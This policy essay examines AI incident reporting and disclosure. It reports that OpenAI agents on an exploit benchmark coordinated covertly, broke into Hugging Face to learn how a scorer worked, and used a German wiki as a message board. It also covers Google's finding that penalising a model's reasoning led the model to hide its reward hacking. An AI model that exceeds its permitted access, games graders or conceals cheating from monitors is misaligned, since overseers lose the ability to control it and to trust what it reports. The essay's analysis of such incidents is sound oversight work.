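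The pressures on the agents are now fairly clear. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be highly persistent, and it rarely gave up.

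The outside investigators, METR and Redwood, also corrected OpenAI's July statement that the agents had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. They concluded that the agents broke in mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. It did not, so the attack was unnecessary. Someone who had read only the July statement might have thought the remedy was to guard the answers better.

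It is harder to say how much the attack reveals about the strength of the safeguards. The models exploited flaws that the software's makers did not know about, which takes skill. But OpenAI had left out many of the protections it uses in its products. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had not run its monitoring software, which reads a model's written reasoning, during the tests that led to the attack. It believes the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If so, a legislature could do a lot of good by requiring companies to use their existing monitors during tests.

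OpenAI was slow to notice the attack. Its alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in and six days after Hugging Face had shut the models out.

There were several earlier signs. According to OpenAI, one agent first wrote a note to another on 12 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the internal service they were using, and staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board.

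OpenAI admits that some of these signs should have led it to act sooner, and the admission is believable because it is embarrassing. But it does not show who decided to carry on or what they knew at the time. A voter or legislator would need to know that to judge whether the company can be trusted to police itself. In August, OpenAI was still reviewing the matter internally.

### The terms of the outside inquiry

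METR and Redwood could not fill that gap because OpenAI had limited what they could investigate. The period it set, 26 June to 13 July, excluded the signs in May and the alert on 19 July. They agreed on seven questions, nearly all about which models were involved, what they did, and why. OpenAI added one of the seven, about whether the benchmark had contributed. The scope excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the security damage went, how well OpenAI had investigated, and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern.

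OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators wrote that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had taken out nothing important to their conclusions.

Three people spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of agents' activity. Many records were far too long for a person to read, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the three could not rule out that the model had misled them. They also disclosed that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of their judgment calls about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions.

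OpenAI deserves some credit for letting the researchers in. It invited them back twice and gave them much fuller data after they pointed out gaps. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had said almost nothing about OpenAI's failures as an organisation. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation, which may get further because it does not depend on an invitation from OpenAI.

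### One case and a record of cases

On 4 September the public heard about another incident. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website* described more than 15,000 edits that AI agents had made to a German-language wiki for programmers. The agents had used the wiki as a message board. Outside researchers found the edits in late August while searching the internet for stray agents. Nolan's (2026) *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* reported that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it. A spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report about it. That is fair, but there was no other report that would have covered the incident.

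OpenAI then said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*, and promised a framework within weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the European code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that the wiki incident fits neither category cleanly.

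The wiki incident was close to what safety engineers call a near miss, an event that could have done serious harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine safety-critical industries, counts both near misses and harmful events as incidents. Near misses are useful partly because they happen more often than disasters, so a regulator can learn from them sooner.

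A count of incidents also needs a denominator, the number of times an incident could have happened. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. That is 58% of the agents that used the board, but only about 2% of all the agents if OpenAI launched 30,000. The 2% figure alone would make the attack look like a rare malfunction. The 58% figure suggests that the overall rate was low in large part because most agents never found the board.

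Nobody has figures like these for the industry. In 2026 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, reviewed what developers publish about their models' effects. It found that people know more than ever about how models are used, but not how common harms and serious incidents are, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that documented reports of AI incidents are increasing. The increase could mean that models have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that more people are looking for incidents.

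The absence of reports is just as hard to interpret. In July, KQED could find only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had publicly disclosed containment failures. It pointed out that the other developers' silence did not mean they had had no such failures. By September, Meta had also disclosed a containment failure.

For some public decisions a single case is enough, while others need a record of many.

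| Public decision | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Whether to require monitoring of internal tests | One well-documented case |
| Whether to penalise a company | A full account of one case, including who knew what |
| How many inspectors to hire | Counts of incidents and near misses |
| Which companies to inspect first | Comparable rates for each company |
| Whether a rule is working | The same counts every year |

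Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack like July's does 10 units of harm. A rule requiring companies to monitor their tests would cost 3 units a year and prevent half of such attacks, so it would be worthwhile if the public expects more than 0.6 attacks a year. One attack in July, with no reason to think it was a fluke, is probably enough to justify the rule. Permanent inspectors at every company would cost 20 units a year and prevent 80% of attacks, which would be worthwhile only above 2.5 attacks a year. A legislator could not learn from the 128 pages of the August reports whether the true number is one or ten.

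### Reporting whatever would change people's minds

Arnold and Llerena would drop the requirement that an event do great harm before a company must report it. They think companies should report the information "most likely to update" the government's or the public's understanding of risk. That would include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. The attack on Hugging Face would plainly qualify, and so would the message board in May.

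Different people would learn different amounts from the same event. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. Eight of California's members of Congress, however, had told Governor Newsom in 2024 that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical", and anyone who believed them had much more to learn from the attack. Reporting rules should therefore not depend on whether an event surprised experts, since experts may have expected something that most legislators had dismissed.

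People can also accept the new evidence and still disagree about the law. Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna said he wanted federal regulation instead. OpenAI's leaders had opposed the bill too, but *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that after the attack the company asked California to strengthen the law that replaced it.

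A more serious problem is that the criterion favours surprises. The fiftieth escape from a test environment changes what people believe about AI much less than the first did, but fifty escapes in a year would matter a lot to a legislature deciding whether to hire inspectors. Arnold and Llerena expect some kinds of event to become less important to report once people understand them. That makes sense for detailed accounts, but if companies stop counting familiar incidents, nobody will notice when they become more frequent. Arnold and Llerena also suggest periodic reports that combine many events, which would solve most of this problem. Companies could then write full accounts of surprising incidents and only count the familiar ones.

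A company's own staff may not be well placed to apply the criterion. The people who looked into the alarm on 27 June did not think it justified stopping the test, so they probably would not have thought it would change the public's view of AI. Arnold and Llerena want an agency with the power to write detailed rules. The agency could ask what would change people's understanding, then give engineers a list of events to report, such as any unauthorised internet access during a test.

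Like the value-of-information formula, the criterion handles accountability poorly. Voters would want to know that a company had broken its promise to fix a weakness, even if nobody learned anything new about models from the incident.

### Do reporting duties punish companies that look for problems?

If companies have to publish the incidents they find, one that watches its models closely may look more dangerous than a careless rival, because it will find more of them. Suppose one company carries out a million test runs a year, catches 80% of escapes, and reports 12. Another carries out 50,000 runs, catches only 10% of escapes, and reports two. The first appears to be six times worse, but it had 15 escapes and its rival had 20. Per run, the rival's models escaped almost 27 times as often.

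OpenAI came forward voluntarily and then faced a state investigation and demands for records from members of Congress, which will not reassure other companies. Arnold and Llerena observe that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that share information will attract more scrutiny than those that don't. This is an argument for requiring every company to report.

A duty to report can still discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum for those assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer of them or do them badly. A reporting law therefore has to require a minimum level of monitoring. It should also make companies publish what share of their test runs they monitor and how well their monitors perform in trials. Without those figures, readers would compare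 the 12 incidents with the two and draw the wrong conclusion.

Governments can also make reporting less risky. Under European guidance, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. American aviation goes further by usually sparing pilots a penalty from the aviation regulator if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

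AI law could make a similar distinction. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports. That would work for near misses, because a legislature can learn how common they are without knowing which companies had them. But it would not work for the attack on Hugging Face, because the victim needed to know who had broken in and voters cannot hold an unnamed company to account. A company that ignored an alarm also should not escape the consequences just by reporting the break-in that followed.

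### What voters and customers could each use

Incident records easily pass the democratic-relevance test. The July case alone could change a vote on whether companies must monitor their internal tests, and the dates of the earlier warnings help people contest OpenAI's decision to continue. The rate of near misses could change how much a government spends on inspection. It helps voters to know how difficult the break-in was and which defences were missing, but the other technical details are much less useful to them.

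Hugging Face's users had the clearest interest as customers. A developer who kept private data or passwords there needed to know on 16 July that someone had broken in, so that she could replace the passwords. The culprit was still unknown, but that made little difference to her.

OpenAI's customers had much less to decide. The company reported that the attack did not affect their data or how its products worked, and the model mainly responsible was never going to be sold. A subscriber might still want to move to a safer company, but Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents, and without comparable incident rates she cannot tell which company is safer. OpenAI's agents were able to fill the German wiki with messages whether or not the people who ran it were customers.

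## How far companies use unreleased models inside the firm

One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Companies also use unreleased models for ordinary work, such as writing code, running experiments and producing data to train other models. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by late February, at least six weeks before the company announced it in early April. During those weeks, the people who run hospitals and waterworks had no way of knowing that the model was in use.

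Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Earlier work reserved the term for models that nobody outside the company can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any model that a company gives "privileged tasks", even if customers can use the same model. These are tasks that shape how the company develops or runs its AI, such as research, generating training data, testing other models, and maintaining the company's core systems.

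Under the earlier definition, Mythos Preview stopped being internally deployed on the day Anthropic's partners got access, even if Anthropic's own researchers kept using it exactly as before. A law that used that definition would let a company end its duty to report by giving the model to a single partner. People do want to know what a company has that nobody else has seen, and the narrow definition covers that. But measuring how much AI contributes to building the next model requires counting released models too.

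### What can go wrong before release

Customers, rivals and journalists can find a model's faults once a company sells it, but until then only the company's staff and the people they invite can. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic spent 24 hours stress-testing the alignment of Mythos Preview (roughly, whether it pursues the goals its makers intended) before staff used it widely. Outsiders may disagree about whether a day was enough, but they could not have objected at the time.

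A flaw in a model that does research can also spread to other models. If the model has goals of its own, or someone has tampered with it, it could distort safety research or put exploitable flaws into code. It could also corrupt the training data of the model that replaces it, and withdrawing the original would not repair the replacement.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automating the research could narrow this gap, because agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which human researchers would never accept. Automation could also widen the gap. For example, a company's staff might make 1,000 changes a week to its training code and review every one. If agents raise the number of changes to 5,000 and the staff, who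 now write less code, review 2,000 of them, then 3,000 changes a week go in unreviewed, even though the staff review twice as many as before.

Chan and colleagues also worry that if a company had far fewer researchers, only a few people would make decisions about dangerous capabilities. Employees act as a check on their employer, though an inconsistent one. The 1,324 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were presumably heard partly because their companies still needed them.

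Faster research would also bring the benefits and dangers of AI sooner. Chan and colleagues think it is not yet clear whether that would be good overall. It depends partly on whether safety research speeds up as much as other AI research, which is doubtful because safety is harder to measure. Legislatures and retraining schemes will probably not speed up much.

### OpenAI's figures for October 2026

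On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published new measurements of how its researchers use AI agents. In October, when researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

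Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, or about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI valued this use at the prices it charges customers, so its own costs are presumably much lower.

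The median had roughly quadrupled in two months, from a little over $600 a day. That fits Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. A year at that rate would multiply use by about 4,000, so the trend cannot last long. But a legislature that sits for only part of the year could easily miss several doublings.

The success rates are less reliable than the spending figures. OpenAI explained in September that it used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, sorted tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If it did the same for October, the true success rate could be quite different from the published one. For example, if 46 tasks clearly succeeded, 54 clearly failed and 50 were unclear, the published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could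 be anywhere from 31% to 64%. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and the people who build its infrastructure.

Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. If a company gave its agents only monitoring and serving code, and raised monitoring's share from 10% to 39%, their overall success rate would rise from about 30% to 46% without any improvement in the model. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, and The Rundown AI points out that this could explain some of the gain.

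Even a perfect measurement of delegated tasks would not give the share of OpenAI's research that AI does, because it leaves out the work researchers did themselves. It also would not show whether anyone read the agents' code before it went into the next model.

For a legislator, OpenAI's interviews with its staff may be more useful than the percentages. Interviewees complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment. They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than AI. These are a few people's impressions, and people are poor judges of where an idea came from. If the interviewees are right, agents had begun to contribute ideas as well as labour. OpenAI will need both from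 them to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee the AI agents. On the first measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

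That 26% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, because the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's is the success rate on tasks its researchers delegated to agents. If they had delegated only a tenth of their work, agents would have done less than 5% of it. Anthropic's is the share of all its AI research that Claude led, weighted by how long the work would take people. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision, and the figure is based partly on Claude's own ratings. To find out which company was further along, a regulator would have to make both use the same definition.

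METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers evidence on whether this activity makes models improve faster. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, though it had no controlled experiment to show this. Progress on research with less clear goals may be slower.

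Most people will have heard a simpler version. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is a fair summary for a news item, but a voter would not learn from it that the measurement covered only clearly defined tasks. Someone who wants to contest the finding needs METR's own account, from which Anthropic had removed much of the evidence.

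### Which facts a public decision needs

Charnock and colleagues sort their proposed disclosures into four categories. Under capabilities, a company would explain how its internal models differ from its public ones, how they score on tests of automated research, and how much of its inference (running trained models) goes to internal models. Under usage, it would report which tasks the models do, how long they work without a person steering them, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. Under safety mitigations, it would describe how it monitors its models, how hard it has tried to defeat its own safeguards, and how the models score on tests for misalignment. Under governance, it would state which uses it forbids, who has access, how it plans to respond to worrying behaviour, and how it updates its rules.

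Chan and colleagues' metrics overlap with this list, but many of them track changes in how a company works. A company would record how many researchers it employs, how they spend their time, and how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. It would examine past errors that human reviewers missed and count the times AI systems subverted its controls. It would also report the "capital share" of its research spending, which rises as the company spends more on computing power relative to staff. OpenAI's November report makes a similar comparison, between agent use and labour costs. Chan and colleagues argue that no single metric is enough. They would be particularly concerned if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while its research output contained more defects.

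Few legislators would read all of this, and they do not need most of it. On many of these subjects, a short answer could change a public decision, while the details matter only to someone checking the answer.

| Subject | What a public decision needs | What only a technical auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Internal and public models | Whether the company has a much more capable model than the ones it sells, and in which fields | Benchmark scores and which model derives from which |
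| Tasks | Whether AI helps to train, test or monitor other models | The exact steps it performs |
| Autonomy | Whether agents typically work alone for minutes or days | Logs and lists of permissions |
| Human review | How many changes to the training process people review, and how many they do not | Review methods and studies of missed errors |
| Monitoring | Whether it covers all internal use, and whether outsiders could evade it | How the monitors work and how to evade them |
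| Computing power | The share that goes to internal research, and how it is changing | Chip-hours for each project |
| Subversion of controls | How often it happens and how serious it is | Full records of each case |
| Access | Roughly how many people can use the most capable model | Staff permissions |

The share of code changes that humans review could change how a legislature votes. A legislature might consider requiring an expert to review every change to a frontier model's training code. If companies already review 95% of changes, the rule would add little work and have little benefit. If they review 20%, it might prevent a disaster, or it might bring research almost to a halt. Legislators would also need to know the total number of changes, because 5% of 1,000 changes is 50 unreviewed changes and 5% of 20,000 is 1,000. The debate does not require anyone to see the code.

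OpenAI's experience in August shows why computing power belongs in the middle column. After preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted where staff could run it. In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the next week. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. Those figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

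Legislators who hope to slow AI research by restricting the most capable models should know that researchers may use the chips for other work instead. The same figures are encouraging for legislators who only want to contain a particular model, because they suggest that a company can restrict it without leaving expensive chips idle. One company's experience over one week cannot show how a national rule would work, but without that evidence few people would have thought to ask the question.

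Charnock and colleagues prioritise four disclosures: which worrying behaviours a company looks for and how it would respond, how the capabilities of its internal and public models differ, what safeguards it has, and how much of its training process human experts review. They chose items that offer a large benefit at little burden or risk to companies, which is sensible if disclosure is voluntary. The list omits computing power, which should probably be near the top for a public deciding how fast AI should advance, even though companies would find it harder to disclose.

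### What California's officials receive

California's SB 53 already covers internal use. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades their oversight. They must also assess that risk and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. New York's RAISE Act also requires confidential quarterly summaries.

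Californians can therefore read how a company intends to manage the risk, but not what it concluded last quarter. Even officials may learn little because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, SB 53 does not specify what companies should disclose about internal deployments. A company could probably comply by reporting that it had assessed the risk and found it low, without mentioning how long its agents work alone or who reviews their code. If each company chooses its own measures, officials will also struggle to compare companies.

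Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, on whose work Charnock and colleagues draw, identify two difficulties for regulators. First, officials know much less than the companies and so cannot assess the risks. Second, a law can require a test or a report when a product launches, but a company may keep training, connecting and redeploying an internal model without any comparable event. A safety assessment that was accurate in March may be out of date by May because the system has changed substantially. Kwon and Casper propose regular reports as well as incident reports.

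Charnock and colleagues would require a report after every significant change in internal use, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. The first condition matters because if use keeps doubling every month, it will grow eightfold between quarterly reports. But the company would have to notice that a change was significant, and OpenAI's staff did not think the June alarm before the Hugging Face attack was serious enough to stop a test. A numerical trigger, such as a doubling of the time agents work alone, would leave less to the staff's judgment.

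### Would disclosure help rivals or speed up a race?

Companies have two serious objections to publishing more. The first is that they would give away trade secrets. A description of where a company uses AI in its training process might show a competitor a technique it had not thought of, and published figures showing a sudden change in computing power might reveal a new training run months before the product appears.

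The other objection is that disclosure could intensify racing, since a company that learns a rival has moved half its computing power to automated research may feel it has to do the same. People who want AI development to slow down have especially good reason to take this seriously. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's assessment, saying they were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

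Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can publish ratios and general summaries, delay publishing more sensitive facts, and give the rest to regulators or to auditors who have agreed to keep it confidential. This is a largely convincing answer to the concern about trade secrets. Knowing what share of code changes people review does not help a competitor train a better model. OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely and have both published figures on their internal use, so they evidently think some such ratios can be published without giving away too much.

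Ratios do less to address the worry about racing, because a jump in the ratio would alarm a rival. Delaying publication helps more, since a six-month-old figure is a poor guide to what a rival is doing today, but it also leaves the legislature with old information. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect figures such as the distribution of computing power confidentially, perhaps to combine them into industry-wide totals. Totals protect companies only if enough of them take part. With two companies, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's, while with five, each would learn only the combined figure for the other four.

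Secrecy might also encourage racing. A company that doesn't know how far its rivals have automated research may assume the worst and hurry, as governments have done when unsure of one another's weapons. Which effect is stronger is hard to know. Charnock and colleagues think disclosure carries minimal risk. That seems too confident for computing power but about right for most of the items on their list.

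Summaries can also mislead readers for reasons unrelated to trade secrets. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, but had not doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

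The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but it left out the company's doubt. Disclosing that doubt would not obviously have helped a competitor. The doubt mattered for policy because an early warning is not very useful if the public learns in November that it may have been due in July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

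Charnock and colleagues argue that companies have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, because regulators could later hold the written record against them. That may deter outright lies, but it does much less to stop a company from choosing the more reassuring of two defensible sentences. Before publication, an auditor who can read both versions of a report could be asked whether a reader of the public one would come away with the same view of the risk. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR's criticism through when it had the right to redact METR's work.

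METR's experience also shows the limits of relying on an auditor. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert might have read it differently. Since the public cannot examine that evidence, a second assessor with the same access would be more useful here than a longer report from METR.

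### A model that nobody can buy

Customers have some reason to care how a company uses AI internally. They may get slower service or tighter usage limits if the company moves computing power from them to its own research. A hospital might worry that an internal model has corrupted the data used to train the product it is buying. A subscriber who objects to automating AI research can cancel.

The hospital has the best case of the three, because tests of the finished product might miss a flaw that someone had hidden well. It would reasonably want assurance that people had checked the training process of the model it was buying. But it would have little need to know how many people can use a model that is not for sale, or what share of the company's chips is devoted to research.

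OpenAI's best-known figures are an exception because they are good advertising as well as evidence about AI research. A software company considering Codex would like to know that agents succeed at 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another, so it can decide what to delegate and where to keep its engineers. It would also like to know that OpenAI's own researchers find agents worth using heavily. To a voter, the difference between monitoring and serving code matters mainly as a sign of how far automation has gone, but the amount of unreviewed work in the next model could affect how she wants the company regulated.

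The two tests give more sharply different results for the use of unreleased models than for the success rates of coding agents, because customers have no purchase to decide on when a model is unreleased. The difference is nearly as sharp for company forecasts, since an automated researcher may never be sold either, but customers do make plans around forecasts of products.

Knowing how companies use unreleased models internally would help a legislature decide when its rules should begin to apply. If companies released their best models within days of finishing them, a law requiring safety tests before release would catch most dangers in time. But such a law would have allowed at least six weeks of internal use of Mythos Preview first, and it would never have applied to the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

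## Results of safety research, including the unwelcome ones

AI companies run experiments to find out how safely their models behave and whether their safety methods work. Some results describe a particular model that customers can use. Others describe a safety method, such as reading a model's reasoning to catch it cheating, and may apply to every company that uses it. A company may decide not to publish either kind of result.

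Politicians have protested about late results on released models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that should have contained this information. Google replied that it had tested the model and that a report was coming. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

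The lawmakers had reason to object to a broken promise, but outsiders can at least test a released model themselves. Outsiders cannot repeat a company's training runs, so if a safety method fails during training, they will usually learn of it only if the company tells them.

### Google's accidental experiment

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps them with hard problems and lets people see how they reached their answers. Suppose researchers ask a model to repair a program so that it passes its tests, and the model edits the tests instead. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model earns a reward in training without doing the job. Anyone who reads the model's reasoning can catch this if the model wrote that it plans to edit the tests.

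During training, a grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader penalises shortcuts and can see the model's written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Google accidentally let a grader see this reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the incident as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

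Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that was not part of any product. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes this passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

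These figures are more worrying together than separately. If the model took 100 shortcuts at first, and the number rose in line with the signs of hacking to 126, it would have left about 11 unmentioned at the start and 46 at the end, four times as many. Anyone judging the model only by how often it wrote about hacking would have thought the problem was more than half solved.

In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a full-sized model. Even at the end of the small run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning still had some use.

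Penalising a model's reasoning may not be the only way to make that reasoning misleading. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an outside attempt to repeat a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, using openly available models and tools. The models again learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour that followed was inconsistent across tests. When the researchers penalised a model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, a common technique, it learned to cheat while writing as if it were solving the problem honestly. The original study had not described this effect.

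### Can a law rely on reading a model's reasoning?

The Hugging Face attack is a good reason to require companies to monitor their tests, which OpenAI does by reading models' reasoning. Google's result is a reason to word such a law carefully. If the law required only that companies read the reasoning, a company could fully comply even after a training accident had made the reasoning unreliable.

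A legislature could also require companies to hide models' reasoning from the grader and to report any lapse. Several companies have reported training on their models' reasoning by accident, so lapses are probably not rare. The legislature could instead require monitors that inspect the work as well as the reasoning, which is how Google noticed the unmentioned shortcuts. Legislators choosing between these rules would want to know that penalties on reasoning can hide cheating, roughly how large the effect was, and whether it has happened to any model in use, but they would not need the training code.

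A law that relies on companies' safety reports at release should make them revise those reports when a better test appears. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark did not yet exist.

### Papers that stay inside

Google published an embarrassing result in this case, but current and former employees have accused it of withholding others. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) lists a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals among the new rules. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research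 restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

An embargo has an ordinary commercial explanation, since a paper about a better training method helps competitors. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reported that, according to researchers, DeepMind had also held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. That is harder to explain as protecting a trade secret. The researchers said the same of work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which a company that cared only about looking better than its rivals would have been happy to publish.

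That December, WIRED reported a similar dispute at OpenAI, though over economic research, which eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, had left in September and wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member had also left. Some of WIRED's sources thought OpenAI had become wary of publishing on job losses and preferred positive findings, such as a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

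OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, and that the team rigorously analyzed disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that people also expected it, as the leading AI company, to take responsibility for the outcomes.

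Both sides could be right, because a team can publish more papers every year and still leave out the unwelcome ones. OpenAI has since published some unflattering findings about its agents, which counts against a blanket policy of publishing only good news but doesn't show what happened to the studies Cunningham's colleagues were worried about. An outsider would need a list of the studies the team had begun and what became of each to settle the matter. Without one, the public has to weigh the claims of frustrated employees against those of a company with a reputation to protect, and the same is true of Google DeepMind.

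### How true results can mislead

A company can mislead people without publishing anything false. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, give the example of Meta, which has published findings that Facebook helps people cope with grief, improves longevity and mobilises voters. They accept that each finding may well be true. But a reader who saw only these papers would get a poor idea of Facebook's overall effect, especially as documents leaked in 2021 showed that Meta had also found harm to teenagers' mental health on Instagram.

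Selection can make a remedy look better than it is, too. Facebook employees published a study in which hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several important accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a remedy that failed. They could not tell whether this was the first thing the company had tried or merely the first that seemed to work, and they suspect the latter. (Hate speech was also falling on other platforms at the time, so the ban may have had less effect than it seemed.)

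The choice of statistical standard can favour one side. In one study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large less than one time in ten. A study of the 2020 election, carried out with outside academics, found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for having tested many effects at once raised the p-value to 0.076, and the researchers treated the result as not significant, though it would have met the threshold used in the well-being study. The correction was good practice, but a legislator comparing the two studies would naturally assume that they used the same threshold.

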